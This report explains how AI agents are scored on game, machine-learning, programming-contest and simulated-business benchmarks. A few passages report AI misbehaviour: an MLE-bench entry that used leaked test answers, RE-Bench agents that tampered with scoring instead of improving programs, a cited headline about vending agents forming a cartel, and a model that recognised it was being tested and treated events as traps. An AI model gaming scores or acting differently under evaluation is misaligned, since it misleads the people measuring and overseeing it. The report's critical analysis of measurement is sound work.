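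The formula very strongly favors rare achievements. Raising the success rate on one achievement from 0% to 1% doubles 1 + sᵢ, and so does raising it from 49% to 99%. The two improvements therefore count equally, even though the first is one extra success in 100 games and the second is 50.

The ranking also depends on writing the success rates as percentages. If the formula used fractions instead (1, 1, 0 and 0 for A, and 0.7, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1 for B), A would score 0.41 and B 0.37, reversing their order. Using percentages is defensible because Hafner wanted to reward agents with a wide range of abilities, but nothing about the game requires it.

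Published Crafter scores are comparable only when they are calculated the same way. In Hafner's paper, expert human players unlocked about 14 of the 22 achievements per game, or 65%, but scored 50.5% on the paper's formula. BALROG instead uses the plain percentage of achievements. Wu and colleagues list leaderboard results on that scale, including 57.3% for Gemini 3 Pro and 49.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini's result is therefore below the experts' comparable figure of about 65%, although it is higher than their formula score of 50.5%.

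### What Minecraft agents have achieved

OpenAI's Video PreTraining (VPT) agent learned to play Minecraft mainly from videos of people playing. Baker and colleagues (2022) paid players to record about 2,000 hours of the game along with their key presses and mouse movements. They used these recordings to train a model to infer players' actions from video. They then used that model to label about 70,000 hours of online videos, and trained the agent to predict the players' actions. VPT took the screen image as input and used a simulated mouse and keyboard 20 times a second, so it had to move the cursor around a menu to craft an item, as a person does.

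After further training by trial and error, with rewards for items on the way to a diamond pickaxe, VPT obtained a diamond in 20% of ten-minute games and made the pickaxe in 2.5%. The same training achieved almost nothing when it began with an untrained network, because random key presses very rarely cut down a tree, let alone make an iron pickaxe. Learning from the videos first was therefore essential.

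DreamerV3, the agent from the Atari 100k comparison that practises inside a learned model of the game, trained without videos. Hafner and colleagues (2023) rewarded it the first time it obtained each of 12 items in a game, the last of which was a diamond. In their first report, they trained 40 copies for 100 million steps each, about 58 days of play per copy, and 24 of them found at least one diamond. They presented DreamerV3 as the first program to find a diamond without human examples.

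The 40 copies of DreamerV3 found diamonds in 50 games in total. A game lasted at most 36,000 steps, so there were at least 111,000 games, and DreamerV3 succeeded in no more than about one in 2,200. It got to within one milestone of VPT, but its success rate over training was at least 400 times lower, partly because that average includes games from early in training. DreamerV3 also had an easier interface than VPT, since it could craft an item with a single action and break blocks faster.

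Voyager left most of the physical control to software. GPT-4 chose a task, wrote a short program to carry it out, read any error messages, and saved working programs for reuse. Within 160 rounds, Voyager found 63 different items, about 3.3 times as many as earlier language-model agents. It made wooden, stone and iron tools in all three runs and a diamond tool in one. Its character kept its belongings after dying, which removed one of the main dangers of normal Minecraft.

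Another 2023 agent, Ghost in the Minecraft (Zhu et al.), obtained a diamond in 67.5% of its attempts. It used written information about the game to break a goal into smaller ones, and acted through structured commands such as "mine" and "craft" instead of a keyboard.

| Agent | How it acts | Main source of knowledge | Diamond result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT (2022) | Mouse and keyboard | 70,000 hours of video | 20% of ten-minute games |
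| DreamerV3 (2023) | Simplified actions, faster digging | Its own play | At most 0.05% of training games |
| Voyager (2023) | Programs written by GPT-4 | GPT-4's training text | Diamond tool in 1 of 3 runs |
| Ghost in the Minecraft (2023) | Structured commands | A language model and written game knowledge | 67.5% of attempts |

The table can't rank the agents, because they had different amounts of time, help and control. VPT's 20% may well be a greater achievement than Ghost in the Minecraft's 67.5%, since VPT had to find and aim at every block itself.

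General-purpose models can now play for much longer. The Tom's Hardware article *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* describes a 141-hour Minecraft test by Vals AI, which evaluates AI models. Astra got further in the test than any previous AI system. After it put its most valuable items in a chest, a creeper (a monster that explodes) destroyed the chest and the character's bed. Astra then spent several hours doing almost nothing but growing potatoes.

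A milestone measure would not record this loss, because an agent keeps the credit for any item it has held. A count of different items would not fall either. The value of Astra's possessions would have dropped sharply, though, and a success rate for recovering from disasters would have counted the hours of farming as a failure.

### Factorio's production score

Factorio is a game about building automated factories. The player mines ore, smelts it, and connects drills, furnaces and assembling machines so that each machine's output supplies the next. The game conventionally ends with a rocket launch, but the player can keep expanding the factory afterward.

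In the *Factorio Learning Environment* (2025), a language model plays by writing Python programs that place machines and inspect what they are doing. Lab play has 24 tasks, so its score has a fixed maximum of 24 successes. In each task, the model starts with all the equipment it needs and has to build a production line that makes a given item at a given rate. The simplest task needs at most two machines to mine iron ore, and the hardest needs close to 100 to make utility science packs, a late-game product.

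Open play has no such target. The model starts a normal game and tries to build the largest factory it can, and the environment tracks the factory's output after every step. It reports milestones, such as making an item for the first time, and a production score, which is the total value of the output. The score values raw materials at fixed prices, and any other item at the price of its ingredients plus a markup for the recipe's complexity and energy use.

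Suppose iron ore is worth 3, an iron plate 4, and a gear made from two plates 9. A model that leaves a few drills and furnaces running can make 10,000 plates, worth 40,000, without learning anything new. Fewer than 4,500 gears are worth as much, but to make them the model also has to supply an assembling machine with plates and remove the finished gears. The production score rises with both scale and complexity, and it keeps rising long after the model has reached every milestone. Advanced products are worth so much more than ore that a good factory can score thousands of times higher than a poor one.

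A high production score can therefore come from a large simple factory or a small complicated one. How the two compare depends on the markup, so a different price list could change the ranking of two models. Reporting milestones alongside the score helps tell them apart, since a high score with few milestones suggests a simple factory.

In the first experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest production score of the six models tested, about 293,000, and completed seven of the 24 lab tasks. The models learned to use electric drills to expand their factories, but none automated more complicated products such as electronic circuits. They often put machines in the wrong place and failed to work out why nothing was moving. Those models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

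### Exploration or recall

Developers often describe these environments as tests of exploration and discovery. Paglieri and colleagues argue that BALROG is hard to solve by memorization because its games generate a new world each time. Wu and colleagues write that knowledge from training transfers poorly to newly generated worlds.

This is true of maps but not of rules. A new Minecraft world puts the trees and caves in different places, but an iron pickaxe still needs three ingots and two sticks, and diamonds are deep underground. MineDojo's library alone contains about 730,000 videos and 7,000 wiki pages about the game. A language model trained on such pages has to find the materials and carry out the steps, but it doesn't have to discover the technology tree.

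Voyager's count of 63 items is hard to interpret as a measure of discovery, because the items were almost certainly in GPT-4's training data. Wang and colleagues found that the count fell by 93% when they replaced GPT-4's choice of tasks with a random one. This shows that choosing good tasks matters, but GPT-4 could have chosen them well either by reasoning about what it had found or by drawing on training data about what players usually do next.

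SPRING, a 2023 agent that received the text of Hafner's paper on Crafter before it played, is the clearest example of how reading helps. With GPT-4 and no practice, it scored 27.3% on Crafter's formula, against 14.5% for DreamerV3, which had practised for a million steps. Both collected about 12 points of reward per game, where each achievement is worth one point, so SPRING scored higher because it more often reached achievements that DreamerV3 rarely did. The paper lists those achievements and explains what each requires, which helps an agent find them.

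However, models don't always act on the rules they know. In BALROG's NetHack games, models often left the dungeon shortly after starting, which ends the game. When Paglieri and colleagues asked them about this separately, the same models correctly said that leaving would be fatal. The models also died from eating rotten food, though they could identify it as dangerous. If the score measured only recall, these models should have done much better than 1.57%.

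Agents that learn only from their own play have no game guides to recall, but they still get help from their rewards. DreamerV3 was rewarded for each of the 12 steps to a diamond in Minecraft, so it had to discover how to make an iron pickaxe, but the rewards already showed that one was worth making. Cornelisse (2026), in *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*, trained a small network from scratch on Craftax, a larger and harder relative of Crafter. The network earned 71% of the maximum possible reward and reached the sixth dungeon level, but it needed 20 billion steps of practice, 20,000 times the usual limit for Crafter.

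A count of new items gives the strongest evidence of exploration when the agent could not have read about them, as in Cornelisse's experiment. When a language model plays Minecraft, the count mostly measures whether it can carry out a plan that many people have already written down. That ability is useful, and the NetHack results show that models can lack it, but it differs from discovery. Changing the recipes would help separate the two, since an agent relying on memory would keep trying to make a pickaxe the old way.

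## Machine-learning engineering scored against human competitors and timed experts

A machine-learning engineer builds models that make predictions, and the usual outcome score is the model's error on data it hasn't seen. That score is hard to interpret without a comparison, because an error of 0.21 might be the best anyone has achieved on one dataset and worse than guessing on another. Evaluators can check where the result would have ranked among people who entered a contest with the same data, or compare how much an agent improved a starting program with how much experts improved it in the same time.

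### MLE-bench and its medals

Kaggle is a website that hosts data-science contests. An organiser publishes a dataset and a metric, teams submit predictions, and a leaderboard ranks them. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turned 75 finished contests into a test for AI agents. The OpenAI researchers started from 5,673 contests, dropped the community-run ones because Kaggle vets them less carefully, and screened the remaining 586 by hand. The tasks include spotting cacti in aerial photographs and predicting how fast mRNA vaccines break down.

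Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret after a contest ends. In those cases the researchers built a new test set, usually from a tenth of the public training data, and checked that a sample submission scored about the same on both test sets. An agent therefore faces different test examples from its human competitors and has slightly less training data.

The agent gets the contest description, the data, a computer with one GPU and 24 hours. It can check whether its submission has a valid format, but not how well it scores. The benchmark places the final score on the contest's old leaderboard and applies Kaggle's medal rules.

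| Teams in the contest | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100–249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 places |
| 250–999 | Top 100 places | Top 50 places | Top 10 places, plus one per 500 teams |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 places, plus one per 500 teams |

The main result is the percentage of attempts that win any medal. This converts a continuous error into a binary result, so the benchmark has a maximum of 100% even where the error could keep falling. Chan and colleagues deliberately set a high bar. Only nine people had ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle contests.

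### The first results

The best agent in 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview in a harness called AIDE, won medals in 16.9% of attempts. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE, but only 4.4% and 0.8% with two general-purpose harnesses. Those two often ended a run early, sometimes within minutes, despite instructions to keep improving for the full 24 hours. AIDE, which was built for Kaggle contests, keeps prompting the model for a better solution until time runs out.

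More than half of o1-preview's medals were gold (9.4% of attempts, against 4.1% silver and 3.4% bronze). This is strange because gold places make up at most about a quarter of the medal places in any contest. An agent whose results were spread evenly over those places would win mostly bronze. One likely reason, which Chan and colleagues mention as a caveat, is that agents can use newer technology than the original entrants had. A pretrained model released after a contest might beat every entry in it.

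The researchers also measured the effect of repeated attempts. If an agent makes n runs at a contest and c of them win medals, the chance that at least one of k runs picked from them wins is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. An agent that wins in 2 of 16 runs has a 12.5% chance of winning with one attempt and a 77% chance with eight. Averaged over all 75 contests, o1-preview's chance rose from 16.9% with one attempt to 34.1% with eight. If its chance had been 16.9% in every contest, eight attempts would have raised it to 77% (1 − 0.831⁸). So o1-preview must have won fairly reliably in a minority of contests and almost never in the rest.

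Other resources helped less. GPT-4o's score rose from 8.7% to 11.8% with 100 hours instead of 24. A second GPU made no clear difference, and in the logs the researchers read, the agent never tried to use it.

### The leaderboard since 2024

Scores rose quickly after that. These are some of the entries on the leaderboard of OpenAI's *MLE-bench* as it stood in April 2026:

| Agent | Language model | Date | Attempts with a medal |
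|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | o1-preview | October 2024 | 17.1% |
| R&D-Agent | o1-preview | May 2025 | 22.4% |
| R&D-Agent | GPT-5 | September 2025 | 35.1% |
| MLE-STAR-Pro-1.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | November 2025 | 38.7% |
| Famou-Agent 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | December 2025 | 59.6% |
| MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | February 2026 | 61.3% |
| Disarray | Four models together | February 2026 | 77.8% |

Much of the increase in scores came from the harness. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 38.7% in one harness and 59.6% in another, though it also had twice as much time in the second.

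Disarray's score needs correcting because its developers acknowledge that it used leaked test answers. OpenAI lists four contests in which the supplied files reveal the answers. These four of the 75 contests account for 5.3 percentage points, so if Disarray won medals in all four because of the leaks, and there are no other leaks, its score would still be about 72%. MLEvolve's score has no such note, and MLEvolve needed only 12 hours.

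On the 22 easiest contests, Disarray won medals in 90.9% of attempts. OpenAI recommends this subset to researchers who can't afford to run the full benchmark, but it now leaves little room for higher scores. On the 15 hardest contests, Disarray scored 71.1%, while most of its closest rivals scored about 40%.

### Why equal medals can mean different results

Chan and colleagues adopted Kaggle's thresholds so that a medal would represent a similar achievement in every contest. Under these thresholds, an agent that finishes 90th of 240 teams wins bronze after beating 62.5% of the field, while one that finishes 110th of 1,000 wins nothing despite beating 89%. The rule is fair if the extra teams in a large contest are mostly casual entrants, but not if they are as serious as the rest. Leaderboards don't record effort. Some teams work for weeks or months, far longer than the agent's 24 hours, while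 others may submit once and leave.

Small differences in error can also decide a medal. OpenAI names three contests where the top score is barely better than the median. In these contests, a tiny improvement, or a slightly easier rebuilt test set, could move an agent past hundreds of teams. In other contests, an agent could halve the winner's error and still get the same gold medal as one that tied for tenth.

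The choice of contests matters even more. Weco AI, which makes the AIDE harness, had claimed that AIDE beat more than half of human competitors on Kaggle contests that the company had selected. Chan and colleagues found that the models available when Weco made that claim beat the median entrant on MLE-bench contests only about 10% of the time.

Another weakness of old contests is that their winners often explained publicly how they won. To check whether GPT-4o was relying on this material, the researchers measured how predictable the text of each contest's page and most popular discussion posts was to the model, which indicates whether it had trained on them. They found no link between predictability and the model's scores. They also rewrote all 75 contest descriptions to hide their origin. GPT-4o won medals in 8.4% of attempts with the rewritten descriptions and 8.5% with the originals.

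This is good evidence about GPT-4o, but all the agents now at the top of the leaderboard use later models, and Chan and colleagues explicitly offer no guarantee about those. A plagiarism detector catches code that closely matches a public solution, but it misses new code based on a winning idea the agent memorized. The simplest remedy would be to keep adding contests that ended after the models were trained.

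*FML-bench* (2025), which sets agents eight machine-learning research problems, argues that MLE-bench emphasizes managing data and formatting submissions, possibly over understanding machine learning. This criticism was strong in 2024, when GPT-4o with AIDE produced a valid submission in only 55% of its attempts. It is weaker now, because an agent that wins medals in 61% of attempts must have formatted at least that many submissions correctly and also built good models. Chan and colleagues themselves raise a limitation that remains more relevant, which is that Kaggle contests come with a clear question, clean data and a chosen metric, whereas researchers often have to work out all three.

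A benchmark can also rank agents without comparing them to people. MLE-Dojo, a training and testing environment built on more than 200 Kaggle challenges, gives each model an Elo score, the rating system used in chess. Elo ratings have no fixed maximum, so they can still distinguish between models that all win medals. But readers can't tell from an Elo rating of 1,214 whether a model is better than a competent engineer.

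### RE-Bench: experts with the same time limit

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, released RE-Bench in November 2024. It built seven machine-learning research problems and had 61 experts make 71 eight-hour attempts at them, rather than using old leaderboards. According to AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, the experts and the agents had the same GPU time and scoring functions. Everyone starts from the same working but poor solution, so nobody's score depends on who else entered.

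The seven problems are scored in different units, so METR rescales each score as researchers do for Atari games. The starting solution scores 0, as random play does in Atari, and a strong solution that METR prepared scores 1, as the human player does. An agent can score above 1.

In one of the seven problems, Fix Embedding, for example, the agent receives a language model whose embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token) are in the wrong order. It has to recover as much of the model's original performance as possible, measured by the loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better. METR's *RE-Bench* defines the result as the natural logarithm of (loss − 1.5). The broken model's loss of 10.5 gives ln 9.0, or 2.20, and the reference solution's loss of 2.8 gives ln 1.3, or 0.26.

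Suppose an agent gets the loss down to 4.0. Its result is ln 2.5, or 0.92, and its normalized score is:

(0.92 − 2.20) / (0.26 − 2.20) = 0.66

A loss of 2.5 would give ln 1.0, which is 0, and a normalized score of 1.13.

The logarithm makes each halving of the distance between the loss and 1.5 add the same 0.36 to the score, whether the loss falls from 10.5 to 6.0 or from 2.8 to 2.15, which suits a problem where the last improvements are the hardest. Without it, the agent with a loss of 4.0 would score 0.84 instead of 0.66, because it has removed most of the original loss. The logarithm also means that the formula has no maximum, since it falls without limit as the loss nears 1.5, although there is a limit to how well the text can be predicted.

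Another problem has a maximum score. Agents train a small chatbot, and a second model judges how often the chatbot's answers beat those of two other models. METR lists a starting win rate of 0.54 and a reference of 0.85, so a chatbot that won every comparison would score (1 − 0.54) / (0.85 − 0.54), or about 1.48. An average over all seven problems therefore combines at least one capped score with some that can keep rising.

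### Why agents led at two hours and people at 32

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* (2025) summarises RE-Bench's best-known result. With two hours for each problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts, but with 32 hours the experts scored twice as high.

The agents' lead at two hours reflects speed more than research ability. An agent can write and test a first solution within minutes, while a person may still be reading the code. A person who has improved nothing yet scores 0, so the ratio between the two scores can be very large early on, even when the agent has not achieved much.

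The 32-hour result needs more care because no expert worked that long. The human score combines separate eight-hour attempts. Agents can also divide their time among separate runs, and METR's method, best-of-k sampling, counts only the highest score from k runs.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes giving the agent 16 two-hour attempts, for a total of 32 hours. The evaluators actually ran each problem 24 times, drew random samples of 16 runs, and took the highest score in each sample. Repeating the draw many times shows how much the result depends on luck.

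Suppose an agent scores 0.3 in nine runs out of ten and 1.2 in the tenth. Its average is 0.39. With 16 runs, the chance of at least one good result is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%, so its expected best score is 1.03. That is about 2.6 times its average, although the individual runs are no better. With 64 runs the expected best is 1.20, and further runs add almost nothing because the agent never scores above 1.2.

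Taking the highest score is reasonable on most of RE-Bench because the agent can see its own score, so it could make 16 attempts by itself and submit the best one. Google DeepMind uses the average for the one problem where the score is hidden. On MLE-bench the agent never sees its test score, so pass@8 overstates what it could achieve without someone telling it which attempt scored highest.

The extra attempts also suggest why people overtook the 2024 agents. Those agents gained mainly from repeated attempts, a benefit that eventually runs out. Each attempt starts from scratch, without anything learned in earlier ones, whereas an expert in the sixth hour can use everything learned in the first five.

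### Newer models on RE-Bench

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports an average normalized score of 1.27, compared with 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. A score of 1 matches METR's reference solution, so both models beat the reference solutions on average. This doesn't establish whether Gemini 3.1 Pro beats the experts at 32 hours, because their result at that budget isn't the one scored as 1. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind left out two of the seven problems because they need internet access, so its average isn't comparable with an average over all seven.

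Google DeepMind highlights a problem in which the agent speeds up a training script. The original script took 300 seconds, the human reference 94, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's version 47. The company calls this double the human baseline, based on the ratio of running times (94 / 47 = 2). Measured by seconds saved, with the original script at 0 and the human reference at 1, the same result would score 1.23 (253 / 206). On a logarithmic scale with the same endpoints, it would score 1.60.

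Even with this result, Google DeepMind found that the model stayed below its warning level for machine-learning research. The company wants to detect the ability to fully automate any team working on AI at Google, at about the same cost. It treats RE-Bench as an early indicator because the benchmark covers only a narrow part of such a team's work. On this view, a low score is much stronger evidence that a model lacks this ability than a high score is that a model has it.

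Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* uses METR's published run logs and counts each run as a pass or a failure. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 97% of its runs, Claude Opus 4.5 62%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 45% and Grok 4 44%. Scored this way, RE-Bench is nearly saturated, because a better model could beat Opus 4.6 by at most three percentage points. The underlying normalized scores could still distinguish a better model from Opus 4.6, provided that both had improved the programs instead of tampering with the scoring, as some agents did.

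### AtCoder contests against people

People in a live contest can use the newest tools and ideas, unlike experts whose results date from 2024. AtCoder, a Japanese programming-contest site, runs heuristic contests in which contestants seek the best solution they can find to an optimization problem too large to solve exactly.

In an example from *ALE-Bench*, a program receives a list of deliveries on a grid. It must choose a set number of them and plan one tour that starts and ends at a depot and makes each pickup before its delivery. The score is the length of the tour, and shorter is better. If the program must choose 10 of 20 deliveries, there are 184,756 possible choices and about 2.4 quadrillion valid orders for each. The program can easily find a valid tour by completing one delivery at a time. A shortest tour exists, but there are too many tours to check them all, so contestants keep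 looking for improvements until time runs out.

*ALE-Bench* (2025) packages 40 such problems from past AtCoder contests as a benchmark, with a smaller set of 10 that an AtCoder contest administrator picked. Like Kaggle, AtCoder supplies the problems and a ranking of human results. The benchmark has the same weakness as MLE-bench, since past problems and discussions of them may be in a model's training data.

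Live contests avoid this because everyone sees the problem for the first time. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* (2025) lists one problem and a ten-hour limit for that year's final, in which an OpenAI agent finished second. Sakana AI, a Japanese AI company, later reported that its ALE-Agent had won AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058 against 804 human participants, using $1,300 of computing. The company calls this the first known case of an AI agent winning a major optimization programming contest in real time.

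Aliyeva (2026), in *AI defeats all programmers at international tournament*, describes the 804 opponents as professional programmers, but Sakana AI itself calls them only participants. The win is still impressive because ALE-Agent had to beat even the best of them. But one four-hour contest is weak evidence of how often the agent would win. The agent also used several leading models at once, which the human contestants presumably did not.

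The 2026 heuristic final included another match between people and an OpenAI agent. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) offered an extra 600,000 yen to any participant who beat the AI and came first. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system beat every finalist in a separate event, the Algorithm Division, by solving all five problems. A program in that division either solves a problem or doesn't, so the system reached the maximum score. That result isn't evidence about heuristic contests, where no contestant knows the best possible score.

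### Speeding up a training program

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an optimization task that the company gives every new Claude model. Claude receives a program that trains a small AI model and has to cut its running time as far as it can, but the faster version must still pass the original tests of correctness. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

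These are Anthropic's own figures for its own models. The comparison between models is fairly convincing because every model starts from the same code and goes through the same checks. Anthropic warns that the multiple isn't the speed-up to expect in a real training project.

The comparison with people is weaker because it gives the time a person needs to reach a 4-times improvement, four to eight hours, rather than the most a person could achieve. A researcher who worked for a month might reach 10 times or 40. RE-Bench reports human scores at several time budgets, but Anthropic gives only one point. Anthropic concludes that Claude has become "superhuman" at this kind of work. Claude probably is faster than people, but Anthropic hasn't shown that Claude's best final program is better than a person's.

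The difference between a speed-up of 4 times and one of 52 times also looks smaller in seconds. If the original program took 520 seconds, the person's version would take 130 and Mythos Preview's would take 10, so the person would save 390 seconds and Mythos Preview 510. The extra two minutes would hardly matter to someone who runs the program once, but someone who runs it all day would get 13 times as much work done with the faster version.

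Anthropic compared agents with human researchers on the open AI safety problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant matching the weak supervisor alone, and 100% meant matching the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers scored about 23% after a week, and a group of Claude agents scored 97%. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, roughly ten times as many as two people work in a week, and used about $18,000 of computing. Their method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, so the high score was partly specific to the test.

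### Newer suites and longer tasks

Other benchmarks now collect many optimization tasks of this kind. Bespoke Labs asks agents to improve a different measure in each task, such as accuracy, speed or prediction error, and warns that the raw scores can't be compared across tasks. The agents have no internet access, and a separate program checks their work.

Comparing agents with humans becomes expensive as agents take on longer work, because paying 61 experts for several months is much harder than paying them for a day each. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, the tasks behind its original measurements mostly took people eight hours or less, so METR needs longer ones.

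One response is to estimate the human time. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) describes MirrorCode, a set of long programming tasks from METR and Epoch AI. Claude Opus 4.7 completed one of them in 14 hours for $251, and the organisations believe it would take a person 2 to 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week, the agent would be 6 to 49 times as fast. This estimate supports the claim that the agent was much faster, but it is too wide to give the precise ratios that RE-Bench's timed attempts made possible.

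## Profit in simulated businesses

In a simulated business, the agent's final balance is the score, so scoring needs no leaderboard or expert baseline. But someone has to build the market, and the balance depends on how that market responds to the agent. Customers and suppliers can follow fixed rules, be played by a language model, or be other agents trying to make their own profit.

### How Vending-Bench works

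Andon Labs, founded by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, released Vending-Bench in February 2025. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate one vending machine. The machine has 12 slots, half for small items and half for large ones. If the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row, the run ends.

The agent looks for products and wholesalers with a real search engine and places its orders by email. If a wholesaler's address is real, GPT-4o writes the wholesaler's reply the next day, based on a web search about the company. The goods arrive a few days after an order. To operate the machine, the agent instructs a second agent, which stands in for a human worker and can fill the machine, set prices and collect the cash. Each action takes between five minutes and five hours of simulated time.

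Backlund and Petersson also ran GPT-4o mini with different settings. Starting with $100, it sold far fewer items, because it had less time to buy stock before the daily fee used up its money. With a fee of $5 a day, every run ended before day 100. Removing the fee didn't increase sales, and the model often waited for the next day instead of trading.

### One day's sales, step by step

The environment simulates customers with an equation rather than a language model. For each product, GPT-4o supplies three numbers, which the environment stores and reuses. The reference price is the price against which customers judge the agent's price. Base sales are the number of units they buy on an ordinary day at the reference price. The price elasticity is how strongly sales respond to a change in price. With an elasticity of −1.5, for example, raising the price by 10% cuts sales by 15%.

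Backlund and Petersson describe the calculation in words. As a formula, it comes to roughly this:

units = base sales × [1 + elasticity × (price − reference) / reference] × day × month × weather × variety + noise

The environment rounds the result to a whole number and limits it to the stock in the machine. Suppose the agent sells cans of soda with a reference price of $2.00, an elasticity of −1.5 and base sales of 8 cans, and charges $2.50 on a sunny Saturday in June.

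1. The price is 25% above the reference, which cuts sales by 37.5%, from 8 cans to 5.
2. Saturday multiplies sales by 1.3, June by 1.2 and the sunshine by 1.1, which gives 8.58.
3. The machine offers slightly too many different products, so the variety factor is 0.9 and sales fall to 7.72. (This factor never cuts sales by more than half.)
4. Random noise adds 0.6, and 8.32 rounds to 8.
5. The machine holds only 6 cans, so customers buy 6.

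The agent takes in $15 and misses two sales because it didn't refill the machine on Friday. The next morning it learns what customers bought, but not which factors affected demand. To estimate price elasticity, it would have to change the price and compare sales on similar days. In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked out that sales rose at weekends, which the one human player never noticed.

The same Saturday shows how much the wholesale price matters. With plenty of stock and no noise, the most profitable selling price would be:

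| Agent pays per can | Best selling price | Cans sold (average) | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $2.17 | 10.8 | $12.61 |
| $1.40 | $2.37 | 9.0 | $8.66 |
| $2.40 | $2.87 | 4.3 | $2.02 |

An agent that buys cans at $1.00 and charges $2.50 instead of $2.17 still makes $11.58, only 8% below the maximum. Paying 40 cents too much for each can costs it nearly a third of its profit. If it pays $2.40 a can, soda sales barely cover the daily fee. Andon Labs saw GPT-5.1 pay that price in the later version of the benchmark, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*.

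### The first results

In the first tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with $2,218 on average over five runs, and OpenAI's o3-mini with $907. One person played for five hours, with the same instructions and tools as the models, and finished with $844. The other seven models averaged less than $844.

The comparison with the person is weak because it rests on a single attempt by someone who had never seen the task. Runs also lasted for 2,000 messages rather than a fixed number of days, and the person reached only day 67, while Sonnet's runs averaged roughly 124 days. The extra time explains only part of the difference, since Sonnet gained about $14 a day and the person about $5.

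The scoring also made these early results look better than they were. The score was the agent's net worth, which included unsold stock at the price the agent had paid for it. A can that cost $2.40 added $2.40 to the score even if the agent could never sell it for that much. Only one of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini ended with more than the original $500 in cash. In the run with the highest net worth, Sonnet ended with no more cash than it started with, and it kept ordering new products when it could have refilled the machine from its own storeroom.

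### What Vending-Bench 2 changed

Andon Labs released a harder version, *Vending-Bench 2*, in November 2025. The agent still starts with $500 and pays $2 a day, but every run now lasts a year unless the agent goes bankrupt. The first version limited each run to a set number of messages, so an agent that checked its stock carefully had fewer days to sell. A year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to Andon Labs' page on the new version.

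The market is also harder. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or advertise one deal and then offer another, and even honest ones try to charge as much as they can. Deliveries arrive late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. Andon Labs based many of these problems on its experience with real vending machines. The agent does get better tools for notes and reminders.

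The score is now the bank balance alone, as stated in the agent's instructions. An agent that spent its last $1,000 on stock on the final day would score $1,000 in the first version but zero in the second. A bank balance is harder to inflate because the agent has to sell the goods first. But the best strategy now is to stop restocking before the end of the year and sell everything, which a shopkeeper wouldn't do if the shop were staying open.

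### How the record rose

Gemini 3 Pro held the early record on the new version with $5,478. Claude Opus 4.6 raised it to $8,018 in February 2026, and Claude Opus 4.7 later reached $10,937. Claude Opus 5 then set a record of $11,182, which TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported in August. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached $15,515, almost three times Gemini 3 Pro's result. GPT-6 Sol followed with $14,428.

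By mid-November, Gemini 4 Carbon held the record with $16,484, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an account of the leaderboard by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. That is about a quarter of the $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a good strategy could earn.

Andon Labs fits a straight line through the successive records and finds a rise of $822 a month. The line has an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit. Some of that fit is automatic, because a series of records can only go up. The company also projects that Chinese models, whose records have risen by $1,047 a month, will catch up with Western ones in October 2027, which assumes that both lines stay straight for another year.

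Individual companies' results have been much less regular. Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than the older Opus 5, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Claude Fable 5.1 made $5,422, slightly less than Gemini 3 Pro had made ten months earlier. But profit for xAI's models rose from $35 with Grok 4.3 to $10,537 with Grok 4.7.

Andon Labs finds that the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and buy their stock cheaply, either by bargaining hard or by finding better suppliers. The second finding fits the soda example.

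High wholesale prices reduced Claude Fable 5.2's profit. It finished 12th with $9,628, which would have ranked fourth in September, before GPT-6 Sol joined the leaderboard. 新智元 reports that it bargained weakly and paid 40% more than necessary for the same goods. It also placed only small orders, so it never qualified for bulk prices. In the soda example, a 40% higher wholesale price cuts profit by 31%.

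Fable 5.2 also knew that it was being tested. It remembered from the Vending-Bench paper that every product has an elasticity, a reference price and base sales. This knowledge was of little use because the paper doesn't give the numbers for any product, though the usual concern is that such knowledge will inflate a model's score. The model's suspicion that events were part of a test may have hurt its result. When a supplier went out of business, the model took it for a trap, and it treated customers' complaints as test questions. Andon Labs says that the model's reluctance to take risks explains only part of its poor result.

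### What a run costs

Running GPT-6 Sol for one simulated year costs $104 in token fees, compared with $476 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $810 for GPT-6 Astra. Andon Labs points out that Sol gets 93% of Astra's score for an eighth of the price. These figures count every token at list price and leave out the discount many providers give for text the model has already processed, so the real bill may be lower.

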